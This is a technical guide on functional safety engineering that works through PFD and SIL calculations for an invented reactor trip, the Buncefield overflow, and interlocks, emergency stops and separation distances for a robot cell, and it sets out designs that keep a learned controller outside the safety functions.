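The remaining evidence is mostly the operating record. If a controller has run for T years without causing a demand, and demands arrive at random at a constant rate, the 95 per cent upper limit on that rate is about 3/T per year. Supporting a claim of 0.1 demands per year therefore takes 30 years without a demand. A claim of 0.8 takes 3.75 years without one, and a ten-year record with three demands supports nearly the same figure.

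Ten identical reactors could collect 30 reactor-years in three calendar years if they all run the same frozen network on the same materials. Statistically, retraining the network restarts the count. The assumption of a constant rate is also weaker here than for a wearing valve, because a new catalyst could suddenly expose the network to conditions outside its training data. Simulated upsets can add evidence, but only about upsets that somebody thought to simulate. For most plants, a figure near 0.1 for a newly installed network is probably a guess. An assessor should ask where it came from, and even a figure of 0.8 needs some support.

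### One transmitter, one controller, one valve

The reactor's trip so far has a single pressure transmitter, a single safety controller and a single shutdown valve. The failures that matter most are the dangerous ones that self-tests don't detect. Engineers write the rate of these failures as λDU, shortened here to λ. For the transmitter λ is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in about 228 years, and for the valve it is 10⁻⁶ per hour. The safety controller has a PFD of 10⁻⁴, as calculated by its maker. Technicians test everything once a year, so the test interval T is 8,760 hours.

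The PFD follows from how a hidden failure accumulates. Just after a successful test, the device works. The probability that it has failed by a time t after the test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is almost exactly λt when the product is small. The probability thus climbs in a straight line from zero to λT, and drops back to zero when the technicians test the device again and repair what they find. A demand can come at any moment in between, so the average counts:

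PFD = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

This gives 2.19 × 10⁻³ for the transmitter and 4.38 × 10⁻³ for the valve. The trip needs all three parts to work, so when their failure probabilities are small, the trip's probability of failure is nearly the sum of theirs. Adding the controller's 10⁻⁴ gives a total of 6.67 × 10⁻³.

The formula leaves out dangerous failures that self-tests detect, on the assumption that they are repaired within hours. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, checks this for a sensor that has three detected failures for every undetected one and takes eight hours to repair. Including the detected failures raises the PFD from 4.38 × 10⁻³ to 4.41 × 10⁻³. The omission matters where repairs take weeks, as on the seabed.

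So the simplest trip falls within SIL 2 but misses the 5 × 10⁻³ that the reactor needs with its conventional controller. The vessel would burst once in 150,000 years instead of once in 200,000. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the LOPA, but this is not a good reason to accept it, because the true risk could be higher than the estimate as well as lower, and the same reasoning would excuse the next small shortfall.

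Testing every six months would close the gap by reducing the total to 3.39 × 10⁻³, but fully closing the valve for a test stops the reactor. Technicians can instead move the valve a fifth of the way and back while the plant runs. This reveals a valve that has seized open but not one that leaks when shut, so Lundteigen treats such partial tests as an addition to the full test.

### Voting and common causes

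The other remedy is redundancy. In two-out-of-three voting (2oo3), engineers install three transmitters, and the controller trips the plant when any two read above the limit. The trip still works if one transmitter is stuck at a low reading. Plants often prefer 2oo3 to 1oo2, in which either of two transmitters can trip the plant alone, because a single falsely high reading can't cause a 2oo3 trip.

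A 2oo3 group fails when two of its transmitters have failed. The probability that both transmitters in a given pair have failed by time t is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the test interval. Three transmitters form three pairs, so the group's PFD is (λT)², or 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. This is less than a hundredth of the PFD of one transmitter.

The improvement is too good to believe, because the calculation treats the three as independent. A technician may calibrate all three against the same faulty gauge, or one frost may freeze all their connecting lines. These are common-cause failures. The standard way to include them is to assume that a fraction β of each device's failures disables the whole group at once. The rest stay independent, and the common part behaves like a single device:

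PFD for 2oo3 = ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2

With β at 5 per cent, independent failures contribute 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ to the group's PFD and common-cause failures contribute 1.10 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of 1.27 × 10⁻⁴. The PFD of the whole trip is 4.61 × 10⁻³, which now meets the target for the conventional controller.

The valve accounts for about 95 per cent of the remaining PFD. One transmitter and two valves would have given a lower PFD of 2.53 × 10⁻³. Tripling the transmitters can still be sensible, because shutdown valves are large and expensive and the rules on fault tolerance described below may require extra transmitters anyway.

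For the learned controller it isn't enough, and the second valve has to come. It sits in series with the first in the feed line, so that either can stop the flow. This is a 1oo2 arrangement, which fails only if both valves stay open:

PFD for 1oo2 = ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With the same β this gives 2.42 × 10⁻⁴, and the total falls to 4.69 × 10⁻⁴.

| Design | Transmitters | Safety controller | Valves | Total PFD | 5 × 10⁻³ (conventional controller) | 6.25 × 10⁻⁴ (learned controller) |
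|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single devices | 2.19 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.38 × 10⁻³ | 6.67 × 10⁻³ | Misses | Misses |
| 2oo3 transmitters, one valve | 1.27 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.38 × 10⁻³ | 4.61 × 10⁻³ | Meets | Misses |
| 2oo3 transmitters, 1oo2 valves | 1.27 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.69 × 10⁻⁴ | Meets | Meets |

### How firm the SIL 3 result is

Common causes account for 70 per cent of the final figure, so its accuracy depends mostly on the estimate of β. Lundteigen gives a typical range of 1 to 10 per cent and says the values rest partly on expert judgement, because common-cause failures are rare. A draft Norwegian data handbook from 2009 gives 6 per cent for process transmitters and 5 per cent for shutdown valves. The reactor's trip meets its target up to a β of about 7.4 per cent, but at 10 per cent its PFD is 7.9 × 10⁻⁴, which is too high to meet the target.

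Designers can influence β. A checklist in the machinery standard IEC 62061 awards points for measures such as separate cable routes, different measuring principles and analysis of field failures, and converts the score into a β between 1 and 10 per cent. A β of 5 per cent is easier to justify for two valves of different makes with separate air supplies than for two identical valves on one air line.

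A refinement in the same Norwegian method doubles the common-cause term for 2oo3 groups, because a group fails if any two of its three members fail. This raises the total to 5.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is just within the target.

The assumption that a proof test finds every hidden failure is harder to defend. Lundteigen gives 85 to 95 per cent as an example of the share found. Suppose that the yearly valve test finds 90 per cent and the rest stay hidden until the company replaces the valves after ten years. A single valve then has a PFD of 8.3 × 10⁻³, nearly double the earlier value. The SIL 2 design misses its target, and so does the SIL 3 design, which has a total PFD of about 7.2 × 10⁻⁴. A careful assessor will therefore ask what the test consists of before checking the calculation.

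The design also leaves little room for a worse network. Above one demand a year, the trip is judged by its hourly failure rate instead of its PFD, and the calculation no longer uses the number of demands. With the relief valve still failing once in 100 times, the reactor could tolerate 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous trip failures per hour, which is SIL 3. Counting the safety controller as a single device with a yearly test, Lundteigen's simplified formulas give the finished trip a rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is only SIL 2. A rise from 0.8 to 1.2 demands a year would therefore make the trip inadequate, even with no fault in the trip.

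### Hardware fault tolerance

In addition to an adequate PFD, IEC 61508 requires a minimum hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of dangerous faults that each part of the trip can have and still work. A single device tolerates none, and neither does a 2oo2 group, because both of its devices must act. Groups arranged as 1oo2 or 2oo3 tolerate one.

Lundteigen explains the rule as a limit on how much to trust the calculation. It is easy to choose optimistic failure rates, and a low enough λ would make any single device look sufficient.

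The standard offers two routes for determining the minimum. Route 1H depends on how well engineers understand the device and on its safe failure fraction, the share of failures that lead to the safe state or show up in self-tests. Simple devices with well-known failure modes, such as most valves, count as type A. Devices with complex electronics or software, such as safety controllers and many modern transmitters, count as type B and are subject to stricter limits.

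| Safe failure fraction | Type A, no fault tolerance | Type A, one fault | Type B, no fault tolerance | Type B, one fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | Not allowed | SIL 1 |
| 60–90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90–99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Above 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

In one of Lundteigen's examples, a SIL 2 trip has a type B transmitter with a safe failure fraction of 85 per cent and a type A valve with 62 per cent. The rule allows a single valve but requires a second transmitter. If the reactor's devices had these fractions, the rule would justify spending on transmitters first, which the PFD alone did not. At SIL 3 the trip would also need a second valve, and even 2oo3 transmitters would not be enough, because type B devices in that band reach only SIL 2 with one fault tolerated. The engineers would have to find transmitters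 with better self-tests.

Route 2H does not use element types or safe failure fractions. It requires tolerance of one fault at SIL 3 and of none for a low-demand SIL 2 function, so the transmitters and valves in both reactor designs pass. The failure rates must come from extensive field experience, and the calculation must allow for their uncertainty, which tends to raise the PFD. Both designs have a single safety controller, so at SIL 3 it needs either internal redundancy or, under Route 1H, a safe failure fraction above 99 per cent. IEC 61511 has its own, simpler scheme.

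### Choosing the trip point

A trip can meet its PFD and still act too late. Goteti defines the process safety time as the period from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. Within that time, the pressure must reach the trip point, the transmitters must register it, the controller must respond, and a valve must close.

The reactor normally runs at 6 bar, its alarm sounds at 7 bar, and the relief valve opens at 10 bar. The trip should act soon enough to keep the relief valve shut. With the feed valve wide open and no cooling, the pressure rises 0.1 bar per second and goes from 6 to 10 bar in 40 seconds. An operator who hears the alarm at 7 bar has 30 seconds before the relief valve opens, which is another reason to give the alarm no credit.

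The engineers work backwards from 10 bar. The transmitters and the controller take one second to respond and a valve takes nine, and the pressure rises by 1 bar in those ten seconds. Material already in the vessel keeps reacting after the feed stops and adds up to 0.8 bar. Measurement error accounts for another 0.2 bar. The highest acceptable trip point is therefore 10 − 1 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 8 bar. A lower trip point would leave more margin, but harmless pressure swings would stop the plant more often.

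The rate of rise and the 0.8 bar both assume no cooling, because the network controls the cooling valve and the trip can't depend on the network.

The pipes and valves are a safer basis than the plant's records for calculating how fast the pressure can rise, because they determine the worst that any controller can do, including a learned one. Suppose that under the old controller the pressure never rose faster than 0.05 bar per second. Engineers using that rate would have allowed 0.5 bar for the response and set the trip at 8.5 bar. If the network then opened the feed fully and shut off the cooling, the pressure could reach 10.5 bar, and the relief valve would open even though every part of the trip had worked as specified.

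### What the specification must record

These decisions go into the safety requirements specification, which the engineers write before detailed design and keep up to date as long as the trip exists. Clause 10.3 of IEC 61511 lists more than two dozen items for the specification. The main entries for the reactor with its learned controller would read as follows.

| Item | Entry for the invented reactor |
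|---|---|
| Safe state | Feed stopped, cooling on |
| Sources of demand and demand rate | Failures and wrong outputs of the control system, including the network; at most 0.8 per year |
| Required reliability | SIL 3, low demand, PFD no higher than 6.25 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Measurement and trip point | Three pressure transmitters, 2oo3, 8.0 bar |
| Response time | Feed stopped within 10 seconds of the pressure reaching 8.0 bar |
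| Action | Close two shutdown valves in series by removing power |
| Proof test | Every year, each transmitter and each valve separately |
| Response to a detected transmitter fault | Alarm, and a trip if nobody repairs it within a set time |
| Reset | By hand, after someone has found the cause |
| Bypass | Who may approve one, for how long, and how it ends |
| Interfaces | Every connection to another system, including the network's |

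Testing the valves separately matters because a test that closes both at once could stop the flow even if one valve had been stuck open for years. The repair timer follows Goteti's specification for a similar trip, where the controller shuts the valve if a failed transmitter is still out of service when the time expires. The clause also covers start-up, manual shutdown, the highest tolerable rate of false trips and the environment the equipment must withstand.

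The entry on demand rate is the most likely to go out of date. It might stay correct for decades with a conventional controller, but with a network, any retraining or change of operating target can alter the rate, and the people who retrain the network may never have seen the document. The plant can treat 0.8 as a condition on the network by counting demands and keeping each new version out of service until someone has checked it against that number.

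### Buncefield: an independent switch that did not work

On 11 December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot north of London, and the vapour exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one, and the fire burned for five days. The COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major industrial hazards, published the official account of the causes, *Buncefield*, in 2011 after the criminal trials.

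Tank 912 had the same separation as the reactor's trip. An automatic gauge measured the level and displayed it in the control room, and an independent high-level switch was meant to close the valves on the incoming pipelines if the level got too high. At 03:05 the gauge stuck while the tank kept filling. The supervisors had come to rely on three alarms to tell them when to act, but all three depended on the gauge's reading, so none sounded. The switch didn't respond either. By 05:37 petrol was running out of the roof vents, and over 250,000 litres had escaped before the explosion shortly after 06:01.

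The switch was less than 18 months old, and a small lever had disabled it. In normal service, the tank's floating deck would rise, lift a weight hanging from the switch and trigger the shutdown. Technicians used the lever to test the circuit. Raising it simulated a full tank, and its horizontal position was the working one. The lever could also drop to a lower position, meant only for tanks where the same model of switch was used to detect a low level. On a tank where the switch was used to detect a high level, the lower position turned it off. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal.

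The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made the padlock's purpose clear to its customers. Staff at the installer, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought it was meant to prevent tampering and left it off, and nobody at the depot knew it was needed. After a periodic test, the lever stayed down or was free to fall.

No PFD formula would have revealed this fault. The term λT/2 assumes that a test leaves the device working, but here the test could disable it, and more frequent tests would have created more chances for that to happen. The fault was systematic, so a second switch of the same model, fitted by the same people, would probably have had it too. In the reactor's LOPA, a disabled trip has a PFD of 1, even though the paperwork still shows SIL 3. The expected interval between burst vessels is then 1,000 years with the conventional controller and 125 years with the network.

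The protection layers at Buncefield had also become less independent of each other. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank came back from maintenance at the end of August. Supervisors often freed it and carried on, and the operations manager didn't know how often it failed. Each failure could have placed a demand on the switch, so the demand rate was far higher than a designer would have assumed for a working gauge. A learned controller can similarly raise the demand rate without anyone noticing. The tank also began to fill faster shortly before the explosion, when the flow in one pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. That increase cuts the time from any given level to overflow by almost 40 per cent.

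Regulators and industry afterwards wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which has a long appendix on applying LOPA to storage tank overflow and another on automatic overfill protection. TAV made a simpler correction, adding a pin that keeps the lever from going below the horizontal.

For the reactor's trip, the nearest equivalent of the lever is the small isolation valve between each transmitter and the vessel. A technician closes it to calibrate the transmitter. If it stays closed, the transmitter keeps reporting the pressure trapped in its connecting line. That reading is plausible and may pass every self-test. A technician who makes this mistake on one transmitter may well repeat it on all three, and voting can't then detect the error. The test procedure should therefore end with a check, preferably by a second person, that each transmitter follows the live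 pressure in the vessel.

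## Building machine interlocks and emergency stops

Unlike the reactor's trip, a guard interlock may have to act hundreds of times a day, and it protects people who stand within reach of the hazard. Wear, stopping time and distance therefore matter more than in a process plant.

The example is an invented robot cell. A robot arm picks metal castings out of a bin and loads them into a fixture. A learned vision model uses the camera image to choose a casting and sends the grip position to the robot controller. A fence surrounds the cell. Every three minutes an operator opens a guard door in the fence to collect finished parts. New castings arrive on a trolley through an opening on the far side, where a laser scanner detects people by scanning just above the floor. Emergency-stop buttons sit beside the door and the opening.

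### From the door to the motors

Opening the door to the robot cell operates two switches. Each has its own circuit to a safety controller, and current flows in both circuits while the door is shut. The robot stops if either circuit opens, so the interlock still works if one contact welds shut. The controller also compares the two circuits and, if only one opens, blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault. A short circuit between the cables could keep current flowing in both circuits, so many controllers send test pulses down each cable at different times and check that no pulse appears on the other. In a smaller cell, a safety relay with fixed internal logic can replace the controller for a single function.

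The controller then switches off its two outputs. In an older design, these outputs keep two contactors closed. The contactors are wired in series in the supply to the motors, so either one can cut the power alone. Each has an auxiliary contact that is mechanically linked to the main contacts and can close only when they are open. Before allowing a restart, the controller checks that both auxiliary contacts have closed. This detects a welded contactor while the other one still works.

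Many newer drives offer safe torque off instead. The drive stays connected to the mains, but its safety circuits block the signals that switch the motor current, so the motor can't produce torque. This avoids wear on contactors, but it doesn't isolate the motor for electrical work. It also doesn't brake the motor, so the arm needs mechanical brakes to hold it up against gravity. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) also lists safe stop 1, a controlled stop that ends in safe torque off, and safely limited speed, which a technician needs when working on a moving machine with its guards disabled.

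Nothing in this chain uses the camera. The vision model may keep sending grip positions after the drives lose torque, but those positions have no effect.

Closing the door must not set the arm moving again. *5.2.2 Manual reset function*, a post on an engineers' forum, quotes the rule from ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems on machines. The stop must last until it is safe to restart and, where the risk assessment requires it, until somebody confirms this with a separate, deliberate manual reset. The reset may work only if all the safety functions are operative, and it must not start any motion itself, but only let the control system accept a start command.

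A person could walk into this cell and the door could swing shut behind them. The reset button therefore belongs outside the fence, where the person pressing it can see the whole cell. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, also has rules on how far such a button must be from anyone reaching for it from inside.

### When cutting the power is the more dangerous choice

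IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Two pages from the robot maker Universal Robots, *Stop Categories* and *Glossary*, describe what the categories mean for a robot arm.

| Stop category | Power to the motors | Behaviour of the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its path |
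| 1 | On until the arm stands still, then off | The arm slows down along its path |
| 2 | Stays on | The arm slows down, then stands still under power |

EN 60204-1, as quoted in a manual from the motor maker JVL, requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment. Category 0 is simpler because it needs no working software, but it isn't always safer.

Suppose the robot holds a casting with an electromagnet. If the stop also cuts power to the magnet, the casting flies off in whatever direction the arm was moving. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft of ISO 13849-2, makes an exception to the de-energisation principle for this kind of hazard, giving the example of a workpiece released through loss of clamping force. The designer can feed the magnet from a supply that the stop doesn't interrupt, or replace it with a spring-closed gripper that needs power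 to open. The gripper is the better choice here because it also holds the casting during a power cut.

A robot that has to balance, such as a two-legged one, is harder to stop because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its posture. If they lose power, it can fall on the person who pressed the button. A category 1 stop keeps the power on long enough for the robot to crouch or sit down. But its balance software must keep working during that time, so if the software is a learned component, the stop depends on it for a second or two. A category 2 stop would leave the robot standing, but it can't be used as an emergency stop. A cautious designer would keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.

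Even for an ordinary arm, a category 1 stop leaves the robot controller briefly controlling the motion. Safe stop 1 limits the damage the controller can do in that time. The drives in the invented cell monitor the deceleration and cut the torque as soon as the arm isn't slowing fast enough. A simpler version uses only a timer, so the designer has to assume that the arm doesn't slow down at all until the timer expires, and then add the time the brakes need to stop it.

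### Rules for the emergency stop

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, contains the main rules for emergency stops. Like the EU's Machinery Regulation, it treats them as an addition to other safeguards and forbids a restart on reset. Its other main requirements are:

- The function is available and operational at all times, and a single human action triggers it.
- It overrides all other functions in every operating mode, but does not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.
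- It stays in force until someone resets it at the device that triggered it. Until then, no start command may work on the operations it stopped.
- Each button stops the whole machine, unless this would create additional hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. If different buttons stop different sections, people must be able to tell which button stops what.
- The function reaches at least PL c, or SIL 1.

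ISO 13850 also requires emergency stops to be designed so that nobody has to consider the consequences before pressing the button. An operator who has learned that the button makes the robot throw castings will hesitate to press it. The designer therefore has to decide the stop category, the gripper's behaviour and any shutdown sequence in advance.

Because the stop signal has priority over all other functions, it also can't wait for approval from the robot's software. A learned planner that finishes placing a casting before it responds to the button would break this rule, even if finishing were usually safer. If finishing is safer, the designer can build the delay into a category 1 stop with conventional logic and a fixed time limit.

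### How a performance level follows from the parts

DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a manual on ISO 13849-1, bases the performance level a function needs on how serious an injury could be, how often and how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the accident. Because a blow from this arm could injure someone permanently, and the operator enters hundreds of times a day but has some chance of stepping back, the function needs PL d.

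The level a design achieves depends mainly on its category, the mean time to dangerous failure of each channel (MTTF<sub>D</sub>), the diagnostic coverage, and the measures against common-cause failure. The category describes the design's structure. Categories B and 1 have a single channel without tests, category 2 adds automatic tests, and categories 3 and 4 have two channels. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself.

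For a part that wears, the MTTF<sub>D</sub> comes from its B10<sub>D</sub>, the number of operations after which 10 per cent of such parts have failed dangerously. Each door switch has a B10<sub>D</sub> of 2,000,000. The plant runs 16 hours a day on 240 days a year, and the door opens 20 times an hour, or 76,800 times a year. The switch therefore takes 26 years to reach 2,000,000 operations. If a tenth of the switches fail in 26 years, the average rate is about one failure per 260 switch-years:

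MTTF<sub>D</sub> = B10<sub>D</sub> / (0.1 × operations per year) = 2,000,000 / 7,680 ≈ 260 years

The owner has to replace the switch after 26 years, so the 260-year figure is not its lifespan. The final draft of ISO's technical report 13849-3, *Safety of machinery*, allows the formula only up to the B10<sub>D</sub> point, because wear becomes severe after that.

The same draft rules out the formula for parts that operate less than about once a month, where wear isn't the main cause of failure. For an emergency-stop button with a B10<sub>D</sub> of 100,000, pressed four times a year, the formula would give an MTTF<sub>D</sub> of 250,000 years, but corrosion or a loose wire would disable the button long before that. Comparing the channels doesn't help much either, because some faults show up only when somebody presses the button. Pressing it regularly as a test is the practical way to find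 those faults.

ISO 13849-1 also caps the MTTF<sub>D</sub> of each channel at 100 years in categories B to 3, and at 2,500 years in category 4. A single switch with an MTTF<sub>D</sub> of 260 years would fail dangerously 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is within the PL d band. The 100-year cap raises the calculated rate to 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is only PL c. According to the ISO draft, the cap is meant to make redundancy and testing necessary for the higher levels, however good a single part may be.

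With two switches, the interlock fails either because a common cause disables both or because one fails undetected and the other fails later. A simplified formula adds these two contributions:

failures per hour ≈ λ²(1 − DC)T + βλ

Here λ is the capped rate of 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, DC is the diagnostic coverage, and T is the service life of 20 years (175,200 hours). β is the common-cause share, which ISO 13849-1's simplified method assumes is 2 per cent. With a DC of 90 per cent, each term comes to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸.

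| Door switches | Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level |
|---|---|---|
| One, no diagnostics | 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ | c |
| Two, 60% diagnostic coverage | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
| Two, 90% diagnostic coverage | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ | e |

According to DGUV, a designer can assume the 2 per cent only if the design scores at least 65 of 100 points on a checklist of eight typical measures against common-cause failures. Like a PFD, the result leaves out systematic faults, such as mounting both switches on one loose bracket.

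The door switches are only the first part of the chain, and the failure rates of its parts add up. Suppose the safety controller contributes 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the robot's stop function 4.4 × 10⁻⁷. The total, including the switches, is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the door interlock as a whole reaches PL d. Because the robot accounts for almost 90 per cent of that total, better door switches would be a waste of money.

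The vision model can affect this calculation without being part of the interlock. If it causes castings to be dropped and the operator has to go in twice as often, the MTTF<sub>D</sub> of each switch falls to 130 years. That is still above the cap, so the performance level doesn't change. But the switches reach their B10<sub>D</sub> after 13 years instead of 26, so the maintenance plan has to include replacing them within the cell's 20-year life.

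### How far away the safeguard must be

A person who walks past the scanner keeps moving while the robot stops. The safeguard must be far enough from the hazard for the robot to stop first. With a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s, a total stopping time of 0.5 seconds and an allowance of 850 mm for an outstretched arm, the distance is:

S = 1,600 × 0.5 + 850 = 1,650 mm

This is the short form of the calculation in the 2010 edition of ISO 13855. The 2024 edition uses S = K × T + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains that K is the approach speed, and T covers the safety devices' response time, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. D<sub>DS</sub> is how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it reacts, and Z covers application-dependent effects such as measurement error.

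The 850 mm still applies to a vertical field, like a curtain across the opening, if it reliably detects only objects thicker than 55 mm, since an arm may pass through unnoticed. The cell's scanner has a horizontal field near the floor, which detects legs, but a person can lean over it. Leuze's *Parallel approach*, a sensor maker's calculation guide, gives a fixed reach of 1,200 mm for this case. With an assumed 100 mm for measurement error, the cell needs a distance of 2,100 mm, so a scanner installed at 1,650 mm would be 450 mm too close.

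| Field across the opening | Walking distance | Reach | Measurement error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, 0.5 s | 800 mm | 850 mm | Assumed zero | 1,650 mm |
| Vertical, 0.8 s | 1,280 mm | 850 mm | Assumed zero | 2,130 mm |
| Near the floor, 0.5 s | 800 mm | 1,200 mm | 100 mm | 2,100 mm |
| Near the floor, 0.8 s | 1,280 mm | 1,200 mm | 100 mm | 2,580 mm |

The extra 0.3 seconds might come from processing a camera image before sending the stop signal. In either arrangement, this delay adds 480 mm to the required distance on every side people can approach from. Putting even a perfectly reliable vision model in the path of the stop signal would therefore require more floor space.

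Better detection can recover some of that space. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) gives the example of a camera or 3D scanner above a robot. If the system detects objects of 70 mm, the required distance is 1,450 mm. At 55 mm it can typically detect an arm from the elbow upwards, so only the forearm and hand can reach through unnoticed. This reduces the allowance for reaching to 388 mm and the required distance to 973 mm. An extra 0.3 seconds of processing would cancel that 477 mm reduction.

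According to Pilz, engineers who measure the stopping time take the highest of ten values. The robot should make those ten stops with the heaviest casting, at the longest reach and the highest speed that the safety functions allow. Measurements taken during normal production cover only the movements that the current vision model triggers, and a retrained model may trigger faster ones.

The guard door needs a similar check. A person walks 800 mm in 0.5 seconds, so a door closer than that to the hazard needs a lock that holds it shut until the robot has stopped. The speeds in ISO 13855 describe walking and arm movements of people aged 14 and over. They don't cover anyone who runs, jumps or falls towards the machine.

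### Speed and separation monitoring

A fixed field stops the robot whenever someone enters it, even if the arm is at the far end of the cell. Speed and separation monitoring instead measures the distance between the person and the moving arm, and slows or stops the arm when that distance is too short for the arm's speed. ISO 13855 calls this "speed and separation control" and defines it as a safety function, so measuring the person's position is part of the safety system.

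Because the arm may move towards the person while it stops, Pilz's version of the dynamic formula adds its travel, S<sub>M</sub>:

S = K × T + D<sub>DS</sub> + S<sub>M</sub> + Z

Suppose the arm moves at 1,000 mm/s, the safety system responds in 0.1 seconds and the arm then takes 0.4 seconds to stop. It travels 100 mm before braking and 200 mm while braking, so S<sub>M</sub> is 300 mm. With the floor-level scanner, the required distance is 800 + 1,200 + 300 + 100 = 2,400 mm. At 250 mm/s the arm brakes in 0.1 seconds and the required distance drops to about 1,660 mm, so a person can come 740 mm closer before the arm has to stop.

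Slowing down can't reduce the distance much further, because 1,200 mm of it is the allowance for leaning over the field. Reducing that allowance requires detecting arms and upper bodies. Learned person detection looks attractive for this, but it would make the learned component part of the safety function.

### What ISO 10218:2025 asks of robots

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition was the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot itself, which ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished application, including the fence, the scanner and the gripper. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, by an author from a robot manufacturer, counts more than 20 required safety functions in the new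 Part 1, up from a few in 2011. It expects every robot maker to have gaps to close.

The previous edition required PL d and category 3 for safety-related control functions in general. The compliance consultancy IBF Solutions says that the new edition largely drops this rule and that Part 2 lists a level for each safety function in an informative annex. The corresponding annex in Part 1, Annex C, is normative, according to the component maker IDEC. A robot manufacturer who claims conformity must therefore meet the levels in Part 1, while the builder of a cell can depart from the levels in Part 2 but should be ready to justify doing so.

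KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview from a maker of robot controls, lists three ways a function can meet the new minimum: PL d with category 3, SIL 2 with tolerance of one hardware fault, or SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. The third option replaces the structural requirement with a stricter limit on the failure rate. That limit is less than half the maximum rate SIL 2 allows, which leaves the rest for door switches, scanners and controllers. The robot in the invented cell only just meets the limit.

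The EU listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, but it did so under the Machinery Directive, the predecessor of the Machinery Regulation. A builder who will sell a cell under the Regulation should check whether the presumption of conformity carries over.

### Where the vision model may act

The vision model can decide almost everything about the work and nothing about whether it is safe to move.

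| Command from the vision model | Takes effect | What overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| Which casting to pick, where to grip it, which path to take | While no stop is active | Every stop, and safety-rated limits on the arm's position |
| How fast to move | Up to the safety-rated speed limit | The drives' speed monitoring |
| Slow down or pause | At any time | Any stop that requires more than the model asked for |
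| Open the gripper | Over the bin or the fixture, while no stop is active | Conventional logic that checks the arm's position |
| Reset or restart after a stop | Never | Only a person can do this, outside the fence |
| Change the scanner's field, or the load and tool settings that the safety functions use | Never | The safety controller's own inputs and locked settings |

The last row is easy to overlook. Many scanners store several fields and switch between them as a machine changes position. If the vision model selected the field, such as a smaller one when it predicted a trolley, its output would determine where people are protected. The scanner could then work perfectly while monitoring the wrong area. The load setting raises the same problem, because a robot carrying more than the load set in its safety functions may take longer to stop.

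The model may slow the arm when it detects someone approaching, which can save production time by avoiding a full stop. The safety calculation does not include this slowing, so the scanner's field has to be as large as it would be if the model never detected anyone.

After a restart, the model should discard its old grip position and take a new image. The operator may have moved the castings, and the robot would otherwise reach for one that is no longer there.

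## Ways to keep a learned controller outside the safety function

The reactor's trip and the robot cell's door interlock both work without any learned component. Engineers still have to decide how much a learned controller may do outside these safety functions. The table lists four designs for the invented reactor, from strictest to loosest. In all four, the same independent trip stops the feed at 8 bar.

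| Design | Path of the network's output | What can stop a bad command before the trip has to |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Screen, operator, control system, valves | The operator |
| Setpoints through a limiter | Limiter, conventional controller, valves | Fixed limits |
| Direct control with a fallback | Switch, valves | A monitor that hands over to a simpler controller |
| Computed safe region | Filter, valves | A filter that corrects each command |

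### Advice that an operator carries out

The network can be limited to giving advice. It receives a one-way copy of the plant data and shows recommended settings on a screen, and an operator decides whether to enter them. If the network stops working, the operator carries on as before.

This design relies on the operator's judgement, so the operator needs enough time and knowledge to disagree with the network. That is realistic for a daily change of target pressure but not during an upset, when the reactor's pressure can rise from the alarm level to the relief valve's set point in 30 seconds. After months of good advice, an operator may also start to approve recommendations out of habit, which effectively puts the network in control of the plant.

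The main drawbacks of having operators carry out a learned controller's recommendations are labour and delay. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that DeepMind and Google built in 2016 to recommend cooling settings for Google's data centres. The operators learned from it, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment. But they found carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked for the same savings without the manual work.

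Limiting a learned controller to advice may work better as a trial stage. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators at the Japanese company ENEOS Materials spent six months reviewing a controller's recommendations and entering the ones they accepted. The company let the controller move the valves only after that period.

### Setpoints through a limiter

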